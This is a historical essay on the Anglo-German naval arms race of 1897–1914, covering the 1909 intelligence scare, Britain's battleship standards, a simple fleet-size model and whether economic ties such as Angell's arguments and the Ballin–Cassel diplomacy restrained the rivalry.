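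Avner Offer had already discussed some of this in *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989), which puts food at the centre of both countries' war planning. His argument does not depend on a sudden financial collapse, since a blockade could wear Germany down through shortages. This makes it easier to accept than Lambert's, though it also makes the British plan less novel.

Germany also prepared for economic pressure. Harrison's *Myths of the Great War* (2014) reports that German officials planned how to feed the population under blockade. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted to leave the Netherlands neutral so that it could serve as a "wind pipe" for overseas trade. The University of Warwick's *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688* (2026) describes a collection of case studies, edited by Harrison and Stephen Broadberry, which shows that countries facing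 such pressure have resisted it, adapted to it or tried to pre-empt it. Moltke's plan for Dutch trade was a form of adaptation. Tirpitz's fleet was, at least in its public justification, an attempt at pre-emption, but it made the British more interested in the economic warfare it was supposed to counter.

### Who wanted the ships at home

Tirpitz also had domestic reasons. In the winter of 1895–96 he wrote privately that the great national task of building a navy, and the economic gains from it, would weaken the appeal of the Social Democrats, the socialist workers' party. The historian Eckart Kehr later saw the fleet as part of a bargain between industrialists and conservative landowners to keep the labour movement out of power. Tirpitz's remark is weak evidence for so broad a theory, because he was then trying to revive a stalled career and used almost any argument that would win support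 for a battle fleet. If the fleet was meant to stop the socialists, it failed, since they became the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912.

The material interests are easier to see. The Navy Laws gave shipyards and steelworks the orders they needed to expand, and once they had expanded they needed more orders. According to Bönker, both governments hesitated to cut naval programmes because of the effect on these industries and the wider economy. German and British navy leagues campaigned for ships, newspapers covered them heavily, and crowds came to fleet reviews and launches. Political parties treated a first-rate navy as the mark of a strong nation, which left little room to debate whether a particular ratio made sense.

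Tirpitz ran a press bureau to stir up support. Hurd describes the mass of Germans as the bureau's "unwilling converts", though as a wartime author he had an obvious reason to blame officials more than the public. Other evidence suggests that much of the enthusiasm was genuine, especially among the educated middle class. The German Navy League sometimes demanded more than Tirpitz did and attacked him personally. He recalled in *My Memoirs* that this made it much easier to get his more moderate programme through the Reichstag.

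Harrison finds that commercial interests in every country opposed war in 1914. But a businessman could want peace between Britain and Germany and still support naval spending. A Hamburg shipowner might want a fleet to protect his ships, and a Clydeside shipbuilder might want another battleship order.

### Was Germany Britain's main concern?

Self-described revisionist historians argue that the British navy did not simply react to Tirpitz. In *Between Empire and Continent*, Andreas Rose argues that Britain was an active power whose own choices helped to destabilise Europe, and that it drew closer to France and Russia largely for imperial reasons. Building on Lambert and Jon Sumida, Rose names four influences on naval policy that had little to do with Germany. Money was short after the Boer War. Torpedoes, submarines and the telegraph were changing warfare. Britain wanted a high-quality, mobile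 navy to counter all modern fleets, especially the French and American. British naval thinkers such as Julian Corbett put less weight on decisive battles between big ships than their foreign counterparts did.

Epstein points out that the older view rests heavily on Arthur Marder, author of *The Anatomy of British Sea Power* (1940). Marder had less than a month in the Admiralty's record office and had to submit questions to its staff, who chose which papers to show him. Sumida, with far better access, concluded that French and Russian cruisers, more than German battleships, had pushed up naval spending around 1900, and that the government had made Fisher First Sea Lord to cut costs. In the revisionist account, Fisher meant to guard home waters with torpedo craft and the oceans with battle cruisers, and the Admiralty found the German scare useful mainly for getting money from the Treasury.

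Seligmann replies that naval intelligence officers were assessing the danger from Germany from the start of the century, and that it is hard to see what threat Russia posed at sea after 1905. His strongest evidence is that Britain ordered 32 dreadnought battleships before August 1914 and stationed them in the North Sea facing Germany. Britain would not have bought these ships if its navy had planned to rely on torpedo craft and battle cruisers.

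Much of the disagreement arises because historians focus on different years. The orders for 32 battleships are strong evidence about policy after 1908 but weak evidence about why Fisher wanted HMS Dreadnought in 1905, and the revisionist case is stronger for that earlier period. Rose concentrates on the years from the Boer War to the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, before the race was most intense. Bönker's dating, which makes Germany a leading concern by 1908, fits most of the evidence on both sides. It also means that Germany started arming against Britain first. Tirpitz chose Britain as his opponent in 1897, about ten years before British building became mainly a response to Germany.

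## How did Britain decide how many battleships it needed?

British governments estimated how many dreadnoughts they might have to face in two or three years' time and added a margin. They had to decide which foreign navies to count and judge how fast those countries could build. Ministers, officials and MPs argued over both questions between 1907 and 1912, and in 1909 the Admiralty badly overestimated German output.

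### Crowe: two explanations, one precaution

Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, made the clearest case for planning without knowing what Germany wanted. In his *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907), written for Sir Edward Grey, he reviewed some twenty years of quarrels between Britain and Germany and considered what could explain them.

One possibility was that Germany was deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and then the seas, and would eventually threaten Britain's existence. This would explain why it stuck so stubbornly to its naval programme. But Crowe argued that a government with such a plan would have tried to keep Britain friendly until its fleet was ready, which Germany had not done.

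The alternative was that Germany wanted trade, colonies and influence but had no clear idea where it was heading. Crowe put this down partly to the emperor's temperament and partly to habit. Bismarck, chancellor until 1890, had bullied Britain in the hope of pushing it into an alliance. Crowe suspected that Bismarck's successors had kept up the bullying after losing sight of its purpose. He compared them to a blackmailer who comes back for more each time the victim pays.

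Crowe did not choose between these explanations, and he argued that a British government did not need to. Unplanned growth could turn into a deliberate bid for dominance at any time, and a dominant position would be just as dangerous to Germany's neighbours if Germany drifted into it as if it had planned it. The size of the German navy could not show which explanation was right, because Germany would be wise to build as powerful a fleet as it could afford in either case.

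Crowe's advice was milder than the tone of his memorandum suggests. He thought Britain should let Germany expand its trade, acquire coaling stations and build whatever fleet it liked. But Britain should stop making concessions for nothing in return, and oppose Germany firmly as soon as British or allied interests suffered. He also thought nothing would discourage the Germans more than seeing Britain lay down two ships for every one of theirs.

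The argument assumes that the precaution does no harm if Germany is merely drifting, but outbuilding Germany two to one might have helped Tirpitz win votes in the Reichstag and so made the hostile reading come true. Crowe saw that trying to dictate the size of the German fleet would make the Germans persevere, but he did not apply the same reasoning to outbuilding them. Events partly support Crowe. According to Sondhaus, Tirpitz all but admitted in private in May 1909 that Germany had lost the race, but he still refused to settle on a ratio that Britain would accept.

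The argument would also apply to any strong country, since France or the United States might turn hostile one day too. Crowe singled out Germany on other grounds. In a passage published separately as *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England* (1907), he wrote that the danger to other nations usually came from a neighbour that was militarily powerful, economically efficient and ambitious. He also thought other countries tolerated British naval supremacy partly because Britain practised free trade, which gave them less to fear than a protectionist sea power would. Crowe therefore treated trade as a reason for other countries to trust Britain, but not as a reason for Britain to trust Germany.

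### What the attachés saw

A two-to-one rule requires only a count of German ships, but the Admiralty also wanted to know what German industry could do. Britain had long relied for its safety on building ships faster than its rivals. If a rival started more ships, British yards could start a larger number later and still finish first. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces how officials came to doubt this advantage.

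Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy had only £500 a year for secret work. The navy relied mainly on its attaché in Berlin, who toured the German yards. In September 1905 Captain Reginald Allenby estimated that four of the best private yards could deliver ten battleships within five years. A year later his successor, Philip Dumas, reported that German yards could build nine of the largest battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months. If speed took priority, six yards could each finish a battleship in two years.

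These figures caused little alarm at first, because turrets took longer to make than hulls. Krupp made most of Germany's heavy guns at its works in Essen, so the Admiralty watched Krupp. H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned in May 1906 that Krupp was installing machinery to produce many more big guns and mountings. His own firm stood to gain if the navy believed him, and the Controller of the Navy asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source." Dumas provided it in 1907, when he saw two workshops going up at Essen, each with 22,000 square metres of floor, to fill German military orders alone.

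In July 1908 Captain Slade, the Director of Naval Intelligence, thought that once Krupp's new plant was running, Germany could double its output and lay down eight or nine battleships a year, finishing each in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier the Admiralty had put Britain's own maximum at six a year, though it expected to finish each in two years.

In mid-1908 the Admiralty had a frightening estimate of German shipbuilding capacity, but it still did not sound the alarm. Seligmann points out that its officials distinguished between what Germany could build and what it was going to build, since money or politics might hold it back. They were waiting for some sign that Germany meant to use its capacity, and were not yet planning against capability alone.

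### Ordered early, finished early

On 13 October 1908 the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships to shipyards, though it was not due to order them until after 1 April 1909. Herbert Heath, who had replaced Dumas as naval attaché, confirmed the story and later wrote that the yards were collecting material. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in.

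The Admiralty sought a second opinion from Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers. Dawson went to Germany in late February 1909. He saw no extra warships at the Blohm und Voss yard in Hamburg, but the plating shop was busier than its known orders justified. The Schichau yard turned him away, so he walked out over the ice in front of it. From there he saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship, on a slip that a small cruiser had just left.

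Dawson also passed on commercial news about nickel, which went into armour and heavy guns. Krupp was buying 1,020 tons for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms together used in a year. An Argentine commission looking to buy warships told the Admiralty that about a hundred large guns were nearing completion at Essen.

The Admiralty used this evidence to forecast German naval strength in the spring of 1912. Germany had nine dreadnoughts and battle cruisers under construction at the end of 1908, and its law provided for four more a year. The third column of the table uses that rate.

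| Estimate | German ships, spring 1912 | What Germany would have had to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Published programme | 13 | All ships up to the 1909 programme |
| Feared | 17 | The 1910 programme as well, within two years of its official start |
| Thought possible | 21 | The 1911 programme as well, within one year of its official start |
| Actual | 10 | |

The Admiralty expected Britain to have 18 ships. By Sondhaus's count, this total included the 12 built or building in February 1909 and the six that the Admiralty first asked for. Eighteen was enough if Germany had 13 ships, but Britain would lead by only one if Germany had 17 and would be behind if Germany had 21.

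The reports of early orders were true. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that his office had promised the battleship *Oldenburg* to Schichau and the battle cruiser *Goeben* to Blohm und Voss months early. He said this had secured a better price. The builders would get no money until the Reichstag had voted it, and the navy expected delivery 36 months after 1 April 1909. According to Sondhaus, only the *Oldenburg* was laid down before that date, and only by a month. Neither ship entered service ahead of schedule.

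The Admiralty then wrongly assumed that a ship ordered early would also be finished early. Slade argued that if Germany began its ships six months before the financial year, it could complete them in little more than two years. Yet the Admiralty had heard a harmless explanation for the early starts. Dumas recalled telling Fisher in August 1908 that the yards were starting ships early to avoid laying off men during a slump. His recollection is credible, because Fisher wrote to McKenna that month about a German plan to use the "slackness of work" in the dockyards to lay down an extra dreadnought.

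German yards in fact needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship. The naval office in Berlin kept changing designs, and its inspections were often late. Krupp and its partner Dillinger made nearly all the armour plate, and the navy could not make them deliver on time because they had no competitors. Seligmann found little sign of these problems in the surviving British intelligence papers. The attachés had been inside the yards and gun works, where they could count slips and measure workshops but could hardly see a late delivery of armour, so estimates based on their visits were likely to be too high.

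Gerald Spicer, an assistant clerk at the Foreign Office, summed up the British attitude when he wrote that what the Germans said they had done or intended to do mattered less than "what they can do when the need arises." Britain's naval leaders had caught Tirpitz ordering ships early, which he had always denied, and they no longer trusted his other assurances. Fisher told a member of the king's staff that Britain needed "a large margin against lying!" Seligmann thinks the naval leaders were prudent to choose the worst interpretation.

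Distrust of Tirpitz was reasonable, but it was not evidence of how fast his yards worked. The figure of 21 fails even Spicer's test, because Germany could not have finished that many ships by the spring of 1912, whatever its intentions.

The figures behind the scare also covered only dreadnoughts. In Hansard's *Pre-Dreadnought Battleships*, McKenna confirmed that in 1912 Britain would have 40 pre-dreadnought first-class battleships less than twenty years old, and Germany would have 20. Adding these to the worst case gives 58 British battleships against 41 German ones. Dreadnoughts were more powerful than older battleships, so the totals overstate British strength, but they make an imminent German victory at sea look much less likely.

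### Four now and four if necessary

On 24 February 1909, after weeks of argument, the cabinet agreed to start four dreadnoughts and to lay down four more by April 1910 if German building made them necessary. This was a sensible response to an uncertain estimate, since within a year the cabinet would know whether the German yards were really working faster.

Conservatives took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." According to Sondhaus, eight was also the most dreadnoughts that British factories could supply with big guns in a year. In March, Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that Germany would have only 13 ships in 1912, and not until late in the year. The Conservative press attacked Asquith for repeating this. When an MP asked for a chart of the German progress that the Admiralty thought possible, McKenna declined to publish one (Hansard 1909).

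In July the government asked Parliament for the other four ships, though there was still no proof that Germany was building faster. Ministers approved them for reasons that had little to do with the original estimate: the cabinet had received no German proposal for a naval agreement, and new Austrian and Italian dreadnoughts had raised worries about the Mediterranean.

The four ships were useful in the long run. In August 1914 Britain had 29 completed ships to Germany's 18, and without the four it would have had 25. But Britain could have ordered them later and got better ships. Churchill argued in his 1912 budget speech, printed by Hansard, that it was "wrong and wasteful" to build a ship before the navy wanted it, because a battleship began to go out of date on the day its design was fixed.

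### Did the Admiralty believe its own figures?

David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". The revisionist Nicholas Lambert wrote that the Admiralty had exploited public fears of Germany for "political and budgetary advantage".

Seligmann bases his reply on what those involved wrote in private and what they risked. Asquith had made McKenna navy minister because he wanted someone sceptical of naval spending, so McKenna's demand for eight ships was an embarrassing reversal. The Sea Lords, the naval officers on the Admiralty's governing board, signed a joint statement on 15 January 1909 and let it be known that they would resign if the government ignored it. One of them, Sir Alfred Winsloe, gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a fellow officer whom he had no reason to deceive. Fisher's motives are harder to judge, because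 he changed his arguments to suit the moment. But he had accepted spending cuts for years, and his refusal in 1909 suggests that the reports had alarmed him.

This is convincing within limits. It is stronger on the belief that Germany had ordered ships early, which was correct, than on the figure of 21, which Winsloe described only as possible.

The junior Sea Lords could also be sincere and still biased. They had already fought for a bigger budget in December 1907, so they were ready to believe evidence that Britain needed more ships. The Admiralty was wary of Mulliner because he sold guns, yet it trusted Dawson, whose firm also stood to gain from new orders. Seligmann suggests this was because Dawson had a naval background. Dawson visited the yards more than a month after the Sea Lords had signed their statement, so his visit could confirm their view but could not have caused it.

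### Whose ships to count

Britain counted German ships anxiously because it had decided to measure its fleet against Germany's. Twenty years earlier, it had measured its fleet against those of France and Russia. In 1889 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, had stated the rule that Britain should match two rival navies, which became known as the two-power standard. Hansard's *Naval Defence*, a debate of May 1909, shows how the rule broke down.

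In November 1908 Arthur Lee, a Conservative MP, had got Asquith to accept a strict version of the two-power standard. Britain would have 10 per cent more capital ships than the next two strongest powers combined, wherever those powers were. This was awkward because the United States now had the second-largest navy. Lee said in the debate that Britain had 52 modern battleships built or building, while Germany and the United States together had 60. Ten per cent more than 60 is 66, so Britain was 14 short. If the government left the United States out, much of the shortfall would disappear.

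In the spring of 1909, ministers left the American navy out when deciding how many battleships Britain needed. Churchill wrote in a letter to the newspapers in April that no "humanly conceivable" combination against Britain would include it. On 27 April McKenna told the Commons that it "would not enter into the account" (Hansard, 1909). When an MP asked whether this was because the Americans had no dreadnoughts, McKenna said it was not.

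Asquith gave distance as the reason in the May debate. If China built ten dreadnoughts, he said, no sensible minister would count them like German or French ones, because their base would be thousands of miles away. He insisted that he was applying the same geographical test to every remote country, not "excluding" the United States.

The distance argument was weak. Lee pointed out that sixteen American battleships had recently sailed round the world. In July another MP noted that Russia had sent a fleet some 13,000 miles to fight Japan, whereas New York was only 2,900 miles from the French port of Brest. The Japanese had destroyed that Russian fleet, so the example partly supported Asquith's argument. But distance could only justify giving American ships less weight, and the government was giving them none. McKenna replied that it was undesirable to discuss hypotheses "for which there is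 no basis" (Hansard, 1909). Brown makes the same point more bluntly in *The Surface Fleets of World War I*, writing that the Admiralty reconsidered its standard in 1908–09 because the United States had become the second naval power and war with it was unthinkable.

Lee agreed that Britain would never fight the United States. He still objected to making an exception for it, because he thought Britain should judge other powers by "their capabilities" and never depend on anyone's goodwill. No one in the debate made a purer case for capability-based planning. The government rejected this reasoning for the United States in the same spring that it applied it to Germany.

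Ministers never said plainly that they had dropped the United States from the two-power standard, which left some confusion. In March 1911 McKenna said the government held to Asquith's 1909 definition, not the 1908 answer (Hansard, 1911). A year later Churchill still spoke as if the standard included the Americans.

France dropped out more gradually. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* shows that British intelligence officers thought poorly of the French and Russian navies well before the agreements of 1904 and 1907. In 1900 the Director of Naval Intelligence called the Russian fleet "an artificial production" that could not last in a long war. The French had good crews, but each new navy minister tended to undo his predecessor's work. Camille Pelletan, who became minister in 1902 and wanted to abandon battleships, caused years of delay to the ones already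 on order. French naval staff officers expected the Russian squadrons to get in the way of their own.

In May 1909, after Japan had defeated Russia and Britain had reached a settlement with France, Asquith still named France alongside Germany as a country whose ships would count in full. In March 1912 Churchill described France and Russia as a danger of the past. He said the two-power rule had made sense when they had the next two strongest navies and were also the most likely enemies. By 1912 a single German fleet close to Britain was the greater danger, and adding another European navy to it would hardly have changed the number of ships Britain needed.

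The amount of trade does not explain these choices. Britain traded more with the United States than with Germany, and less with France, yet the government stopped counting both the American and French navies. It had settled its quarrels with France and saw no cause for war with the United States, whereas Germany was building a battle fleet a few hundred miles from the British coast. The government first chose which navies to count on political grounds, then decided how many ships to build based on those navies' capability. Trade may have helped make an Anglo-American war unthinkable, but the reasons Asquith and McKenna gave were distance and the lack of any prospect of war.

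### Sixteen to ten

Churchill announced the new rule on 18 March 1912. The Admiralty would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany, and he said it had already been doing so "during recent years".

The rule tied British building to Germany's existing law, which provided for two new ships a year over the next six years, twelve in all. Britain would lay down four and three in alternate years, making 21. That is 75 per cent more than twelve, because Britain also had to keep up its lead in the total number of ships. If Germany added ships to its law, Britain would build two for each of them, which was Crowe's ratio, but Churchill rejected two to one as a general rule "at the present time". He also promised to cut the British programme if Germany cut its own, and suggested that both countries skip a year.

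Churchill thought a 60 per cent lead was enough only because Britain had so many good older battleships. As they aged, the lead in new ships would have to grow. He also argued that percentages were a peacetime way of comparing fleets, and that in war the difference in numbers mattered. If a fleet of sixteen fights a fleet of ten and they lose ship for ship, the larger side has six left and the smaller has none. In February 1913 he confirmed that Britain would have its 60 per cent lead in completed dreadnoughts at the end of March, according to Hansard (1913).

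The standard covered capital ships, and Brown notes that these took so much money that little was left for minesweeping or for protecting merchant ships. Because the standard counted dreadnoughts, it did not measure how well the Admiralty could escort the food ships Britain relied on.

### The arithmetic of a safe fleet

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the chance of war ought to have mattered. No British official used it.

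Suppose a country chooses the number of ships, F, that makes the following total as small as possible:

total cost = F + p × L × e^(−aF/R)

- F is also the cost of the fleet, because the model measures all costs in ships.
- p is the chance of war with the rival during the life of the fleet.
- L is the loss from defeat, measured in ship costs.
- R is the size of the rival fleet.
- e^(−aF/R) is the chance of losing if war comes. It falls as F grows relative to R, and a larger a makes it fall faster.

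Another ship is worth building as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than one ship's cost. The best fleet is the one at which the next ship would only just pay for itself. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives:

F = (R/a) × ln(pLa/R)

Suppose a = 3 and L = 10,000. Churchill's figures imply that a capital ship cost a little over £2 million, so L is about ten years of British national income. That is a huge loss, but British ministers believed that defeat at sea could mean starvation or invasion. The table compares the best fleet with the one the 60 per cent standard would require.

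| Chance of war (p) | Rival fleet (R) | Best fleet (F) | 60 per cent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13 | 24 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.02 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 17 | 29 | 27 |
| 0.10 | 21 | 35 | 34 |
| 0.02 | 21 | 23 | 34 |

Halving the chance of war from 10 to 5 per cent reduces the number of battleships needed by only about three. Raising the estimate of the rival fleet from 13 to 21, as the Admiralty did in 1909, adds about eleven. To cancel that increase, the chance of war would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. So if trade with Germany had halved the risk of war, it would have reduced the number of battleships needed by much less than one alarming report about Krupp increased it.

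The difference arises because p appears only inside the logarithm, while R also multiplies the whole expression. When defeat would be so damaging, even a small chance of war justifies a large fleet. The 60 per cent standard leaves out p, so it would require the same fleet whether war was almost certain or very unlikely. It happens to give nearly the right answer when the chance of war is between 5 and 10 per cent.

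Setting a at 3 favours the defender, because a country with a fleet equal to its rival's would then lose only about one war in twenty. With a at 1.5, the best fleet against 13 ships rises to 41. But the chance of war would still have to fall below 3 per cent to offset a rise in the rival fleet from 13 to 21.

The model also treats p and R as fixed, as Crowe's argument does. If building more ships makes the rival build more or makes war more likely, the best fleet size is harder to find, and a planner who uses the formula will build too many ships.

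Under the formula, the best number of ships against a rival fleet of 13 falls to zero once p, the chance of war, drops below about one in 2,300. Ministers treated the United States in roughly this way. They judged the risk of war too small to matter and left out the whole American fleet, rather than counting a fraction of it. Relations with Germany would have had to become almost as good to make a comparable difference to the number of British ships.

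## Did economic ties restrain the naval rivalry?

Economic ties helped improve relations between Britain and Germany after 1912. They may also have made war less likely in some crises, though this is harder to show. But there is almost no sign that they changed how many battleships either country thought it needed. Bankers, shipowners and a best-selling author told the two governments that they had too much to lose from a war, and ministers often agreed but still ordered more ships.

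### Norman Angell and his admirers

The best-known economic argument for peace came from Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910), which expanded his 1909 pamphlet on the Anglo-German rivalry. Angell attacked the belief that a country grows richer by conquering others. Modern wealth, he wrote, rests on credit and contracts. An invader who seized it would bring down the credit system and hurt its own banks and merchants, while one who respected private property would gain nothing, because the owners would keep what they had. As an example, he wrote that no individual German had acquired Alsatian property as spoils when Germany annexed Alsace.

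Angell also argued that military power did not make countries prosperous. He pointed out that Belgium's 3 per cent government bonds sold at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors were readier to lend to the weaker state. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because Germany was borrowing heavily, partly for its fleet, and much of Belgium's safety came from a guarantee by the great powers.

Angell argued that war was futile, even for the winner, but not that it was impossible. A futile war can still happen if leaders believe they will gain from it. In the chapter *The Relation of Defence to Aggression*, he therefore accepted that Britain had to consider what Germany believed its interests to be, whatever they really were. As long as Germans thought they could gain by force, Britain had to arm and keep its relative position.

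Angell compared the problem to a bank in a mining town that robbers kept attacking because it held gold for the miners' wages. The attacks stopped when the mining company began paying by cheque. Angell hoped his book would do the same for Europe by removing the motive for attack. But a bank still needs guards until the robbers learn that the gold has gone. Likewise, a British minister who accepted the book's argument had no reason to cancel a battleship until the Germans accepted it too. *New Liberalism and the Edwardian Public Sphere* (Vieira, 2012) reports that the book sold more than two million copies between 1910 and 1913, but only 11,000 of them in Germany by June 1913.

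British officials read Angell in much this spirit. Lord Esher, a member of the Committee of Imperial Defence, wrote to him in January 1910 that the work could be "epoch making", according to *Norman Angell and The Great Illusion*. Vieira adds that Esher became still keener after hearing a subcommittee under Lord Desart discuss the thesis. The subcommittee's members were considering this economic case against war while planning how to stop trade with Germany in wartime.

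Esher and Arthur Balfour, who in 1909 had forecast thirteen German dreadnoughts, helped set up a foundation to spread Angell's ideas, with money from the industrialist Richard Garton. Ceadel (2015), in *Angell, Ralph Norman*, explains that some British conservatives hoped German fleet-builders would be persuaded by his argument. To please such backers, Angell promised not to cut the British defence budget "by a single sovereign" until everyone accepted his thesis. In a lecture reviewed by The Spectator (1912), Esher broadly agreed with Angell but said he would regard Angell as an enemy of the country if his teaching persuaded people to stop building fleets.

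Winston Churchill had once argued that economic ties restrained war. In a speech of August 1908, quoted by Maurer (2014), Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, said that "the prosaic bonds of commerce" were helping to settle disputes, and that the danger of an economic collapse restrained even reckless statesmen. By 1912 he was in charge of the navy. When several Balkan states went to war with Turkey that year, he cited the war as evidence against Angell, saying in a speech that the "money power" had tried to prevent it and failed. Angell (1912) set out to answer that speech in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*. Maurer thinks the growth of the German fleet changed Churchill's mind about German intentions, though Churchill's new job probably mattered as well.

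Angell concluded in his autobiography that *The Great Illusion* had not visibly influenced policy. Vieira argues that this doesn't make Angell a failure, since he wanted to improve public debate and did so. But the size of the British fleet was a matter of policy, and Angell seems right that the book had no visible effect on it.

### Two businessmen

Albert Ballin ran the Hamburg-America Line, the largest steamship company in the world, and had more to lose from a war than most people. According to Brinkmann's *Ballin, Albert* (2015), he supported the German fleet at first but changed his mind in 1907–08 as relations with Britain worsened. When war came, 95 of the company's 175 large ships were in foreign ports, twelve of them in enemy hands.

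Ballin's partner in seeking a naval agreement was Sir Ernest Cassel, a German-born London financier and close friend of King Edward VII. Bernhard Huldermann's biography, *Albert Ballin* (1922), describes their first conversation, in the summer of 1908. Cassel said that fear of Germany drove British policy towards France and Russia, and that the state of German finances would make it hard for Germany to fight. He suggested that Britain, France and Russia might one day ask Germany when it meant to stop building warships. Ballin answered that such a question would mean war. Bernhard von Bülow, the German chancellor, approved of this reply. So even a shipowner who wanted an agreement would not accept an outside demand to limit the fleet.

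According to Huldermann, Cassel's circle wanted a settlement so that Britain could keep its supremacy at sea for less money, and the Liberal government needed the savings for social reform. He says little about protecting trade with Germany as a motive. The businessmen were useful because they knew the two monarchs and could carry messages that diplomats could not, but they had no way to penalize either government for refusing a settlement.

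### French money and the Agadir crisis

Lenders seemed to have more power than shipowners. French banks had long financed German industry by buying its bills before they fell due. Huldermann says this was a serious menace to Germany in past crises, but that by 1908 the country had enough capital of its own to remove the danger. The events of 1911 suggest he was too optimistic.

In July 1911, as French troops were taking control of Morocco, Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir to press France for compensation. French banks called in short-term loans during the crisis. In early September share prices in Berlin fell sharply and savers withdrew deposits. In November Germany recognised French control of Morocco in return for part of the French Congo. This sequence of events does not prove that the bankers forced Germany to back down.

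The timing makes it doubtful that the financial panic forced Germany to back down over Morocco. Germany demanded all of the French Congo in mid-July. David Lloyd George then warned publicly that Britain would not let itself be ignored, and the German government was already reducing its demands in August, before the worst of the panic. The loss of credit probably made it harder for Germany to raise its demands again, but it was one pressure among several, and the emperor had shown little wish to fight over Morocco.

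Germany also responded to the crisis in ways that the economic argument for peace does not predict. Its central bank built up gold reserves so that foreign lenders would have less power over the country next time, and Tirpitz used public anger over the settlement to demand another navy law. Even if French money helped to prevent a war in 1911, it did not slow the naval buildup.

### Haldane in Berlin

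Ballin and Cassel carried the messages that brought Richard Haldane, the British war minister, to Berlin in February 1912. Haldane understood that the emperor had asked for talks, but the emperor took the British approach as proof that his fleet had frightened London.

Haldane told the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, that Britain depended on the sea for food and raw materials and would lay down two ships for each one that Germany added. He therefore used Britain's dependence on trade as a reason to build more ships. Bethmann blamed his admirals and generals, and suggested that Germany might build more slowly if each country promised benevolent neutrality whenever the other became entangled in a war.

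Haldane could not accept this, because it would have stopped Britain from helping France if Germany attacked France and tried to take the Channel ports. The two men redrafted the formula so that each country promised only that it would not attack the other without provocation or join others in doing so. This was worth far less to Germany, because its most likely wars were with France and Russia.

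The other obstacle was the navy law. The emperor gave Haldane a copy of the draft, which Haldane put in his pocket unread because it was long and complicated. The Admiralty studied it in London and found large increases in men, submarines and small craft as well as the extra battleships. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, says the increases caused genuine shock. The cabinet still agreed on a version of the no-attack formula, which Langhorne considers a real concession. On 18 March Bethmann rejected the formula as "worthless to our purpose."

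A thesis on the mission, *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, disputes the common view that Bethmann never retreated from his demand for absolute neutrality. He may well have been more flexible than his critics allow, but Tirpitz could still block any agreement that limited the fleet. Not all British officials were eager for a settlement either. Sir Arthur Nicolson, the permanent head of the Foreign Office, wrote in July 1912 that he was now putting all his efforts into preventing an understanding, because he feared offending France and Russia.

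### The naval holiday

On the day Bethmann rejected the British formula, Churchill used his first budget speech as navy minister to offer Germany a simpler arrangement that neither country would have to sign. If Germany did not start the three capital ships due in 1913, Britain would not start its five. In March and October 1913, he offered to drop four British ships planned for 1914 if Germany dropped two. He put the savings over three years at £12 million for Britain and £6 million for Germany.

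The exchange would have left the two fleets in about the same proportion. In August 1914 Britain had 45 ships built or building and Germany had 26, a British lead of 73 per cent. With four more British and two more German ships, the lead would have been 75 per cent. Germany could have saved the money without falling further behind, but its government never seriously considered the idea.

The emperor replied that a naval holiday was possible only between allies. German diplomats privately asked Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, to discourage further public offers, while Bethmann told the Reichstag that he had received no formal proposal. In February 1914 Tirpitz said he would also refuse a formal proposal. One reason was that a year without orders could put shipyard workers out of a job. Wilfred Henderson, the British naval attaché, gave a political reason in a report that Langhorne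 quotes. He thought the German government might have liked to spend the savings on social insurance, but the public had come to believe in a fleet of a fixed size by a fixed date.

Historians disagree about how serious Churchill was about a naval holiday. Bönker, in 1914-1918-online, calls the talk of naval holidays after 1912 purely propagandistic. Maurer thinks Churchill sincerely wanted to end the competition but also needed to reassure Liberals who disliked naval spending. Both motives appear in a note Churchill wrote to Grey and the prime minister in May 1914. He did not expect the Germans to agree, but said that making the case to them would help him with critics of the naval budget.

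The note concerned a last attempt by Ballin and Cassel to bring Churchill and Tirpitz together when British battleships visited the German port of Kiel in June 1914. Besides the naval holiday, Churchill wanted to discuss limits on the size of ships, less concentration of fleets in home waters, and mutual inspection of shipyards, which might have prevented the mistaken estimates of 1909. Grey stopped Churchill from going and suggested that the naval attachés talk first. Maurer makes clear that the emperor and Tirpitz had not changed their positions either, so a meeting would probably have changed nothing.

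### Friendlier relations with the ships left out

The two governments cooperated much more successfully on other subjects. They worked together to keep the Balkan wars of 1912–13 from spreading. In 1913 they initialled an agreement dividing their interests in Portugal's African colonies if Portugal could no longer hold them, but they never signed it because Grey wanted to publish the terms and Germany did not. In June 1914 they initialled a settlement on the Baghdad Railway, a German-led project to link Constantinople with the Persian Gulf. Germany agreed not to extend the line beyond Basra without British consent, and Britain dropped its opposition. The German emperor had offered Haldane something similar in 1907, but Berlin had backed out of the wider talks it required.

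Business interests clearly helped these talks, because a railway and colonial concessions can be shared out, and each country's investors gained from knowing where they stood. The talks are the best evidence that economic ties improved the tone of diplomacy.

Anglo-German talks on other issues succeeded partly because diplomats kept the naval race out of them. When Churchill repeated his offer of a naval holiday, a pause in warship building, in March 1913, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, admitted that the speech was friendly but regretted it because the newspapers would start arguing about ships again. A German ambassador had told Grey in August 1912 that better relations would eventually make the naval competition look absurd. Langhorne finds that this did not happen, and that neither Haldane's visit nor co-operation over the Balkans changed the naval question.

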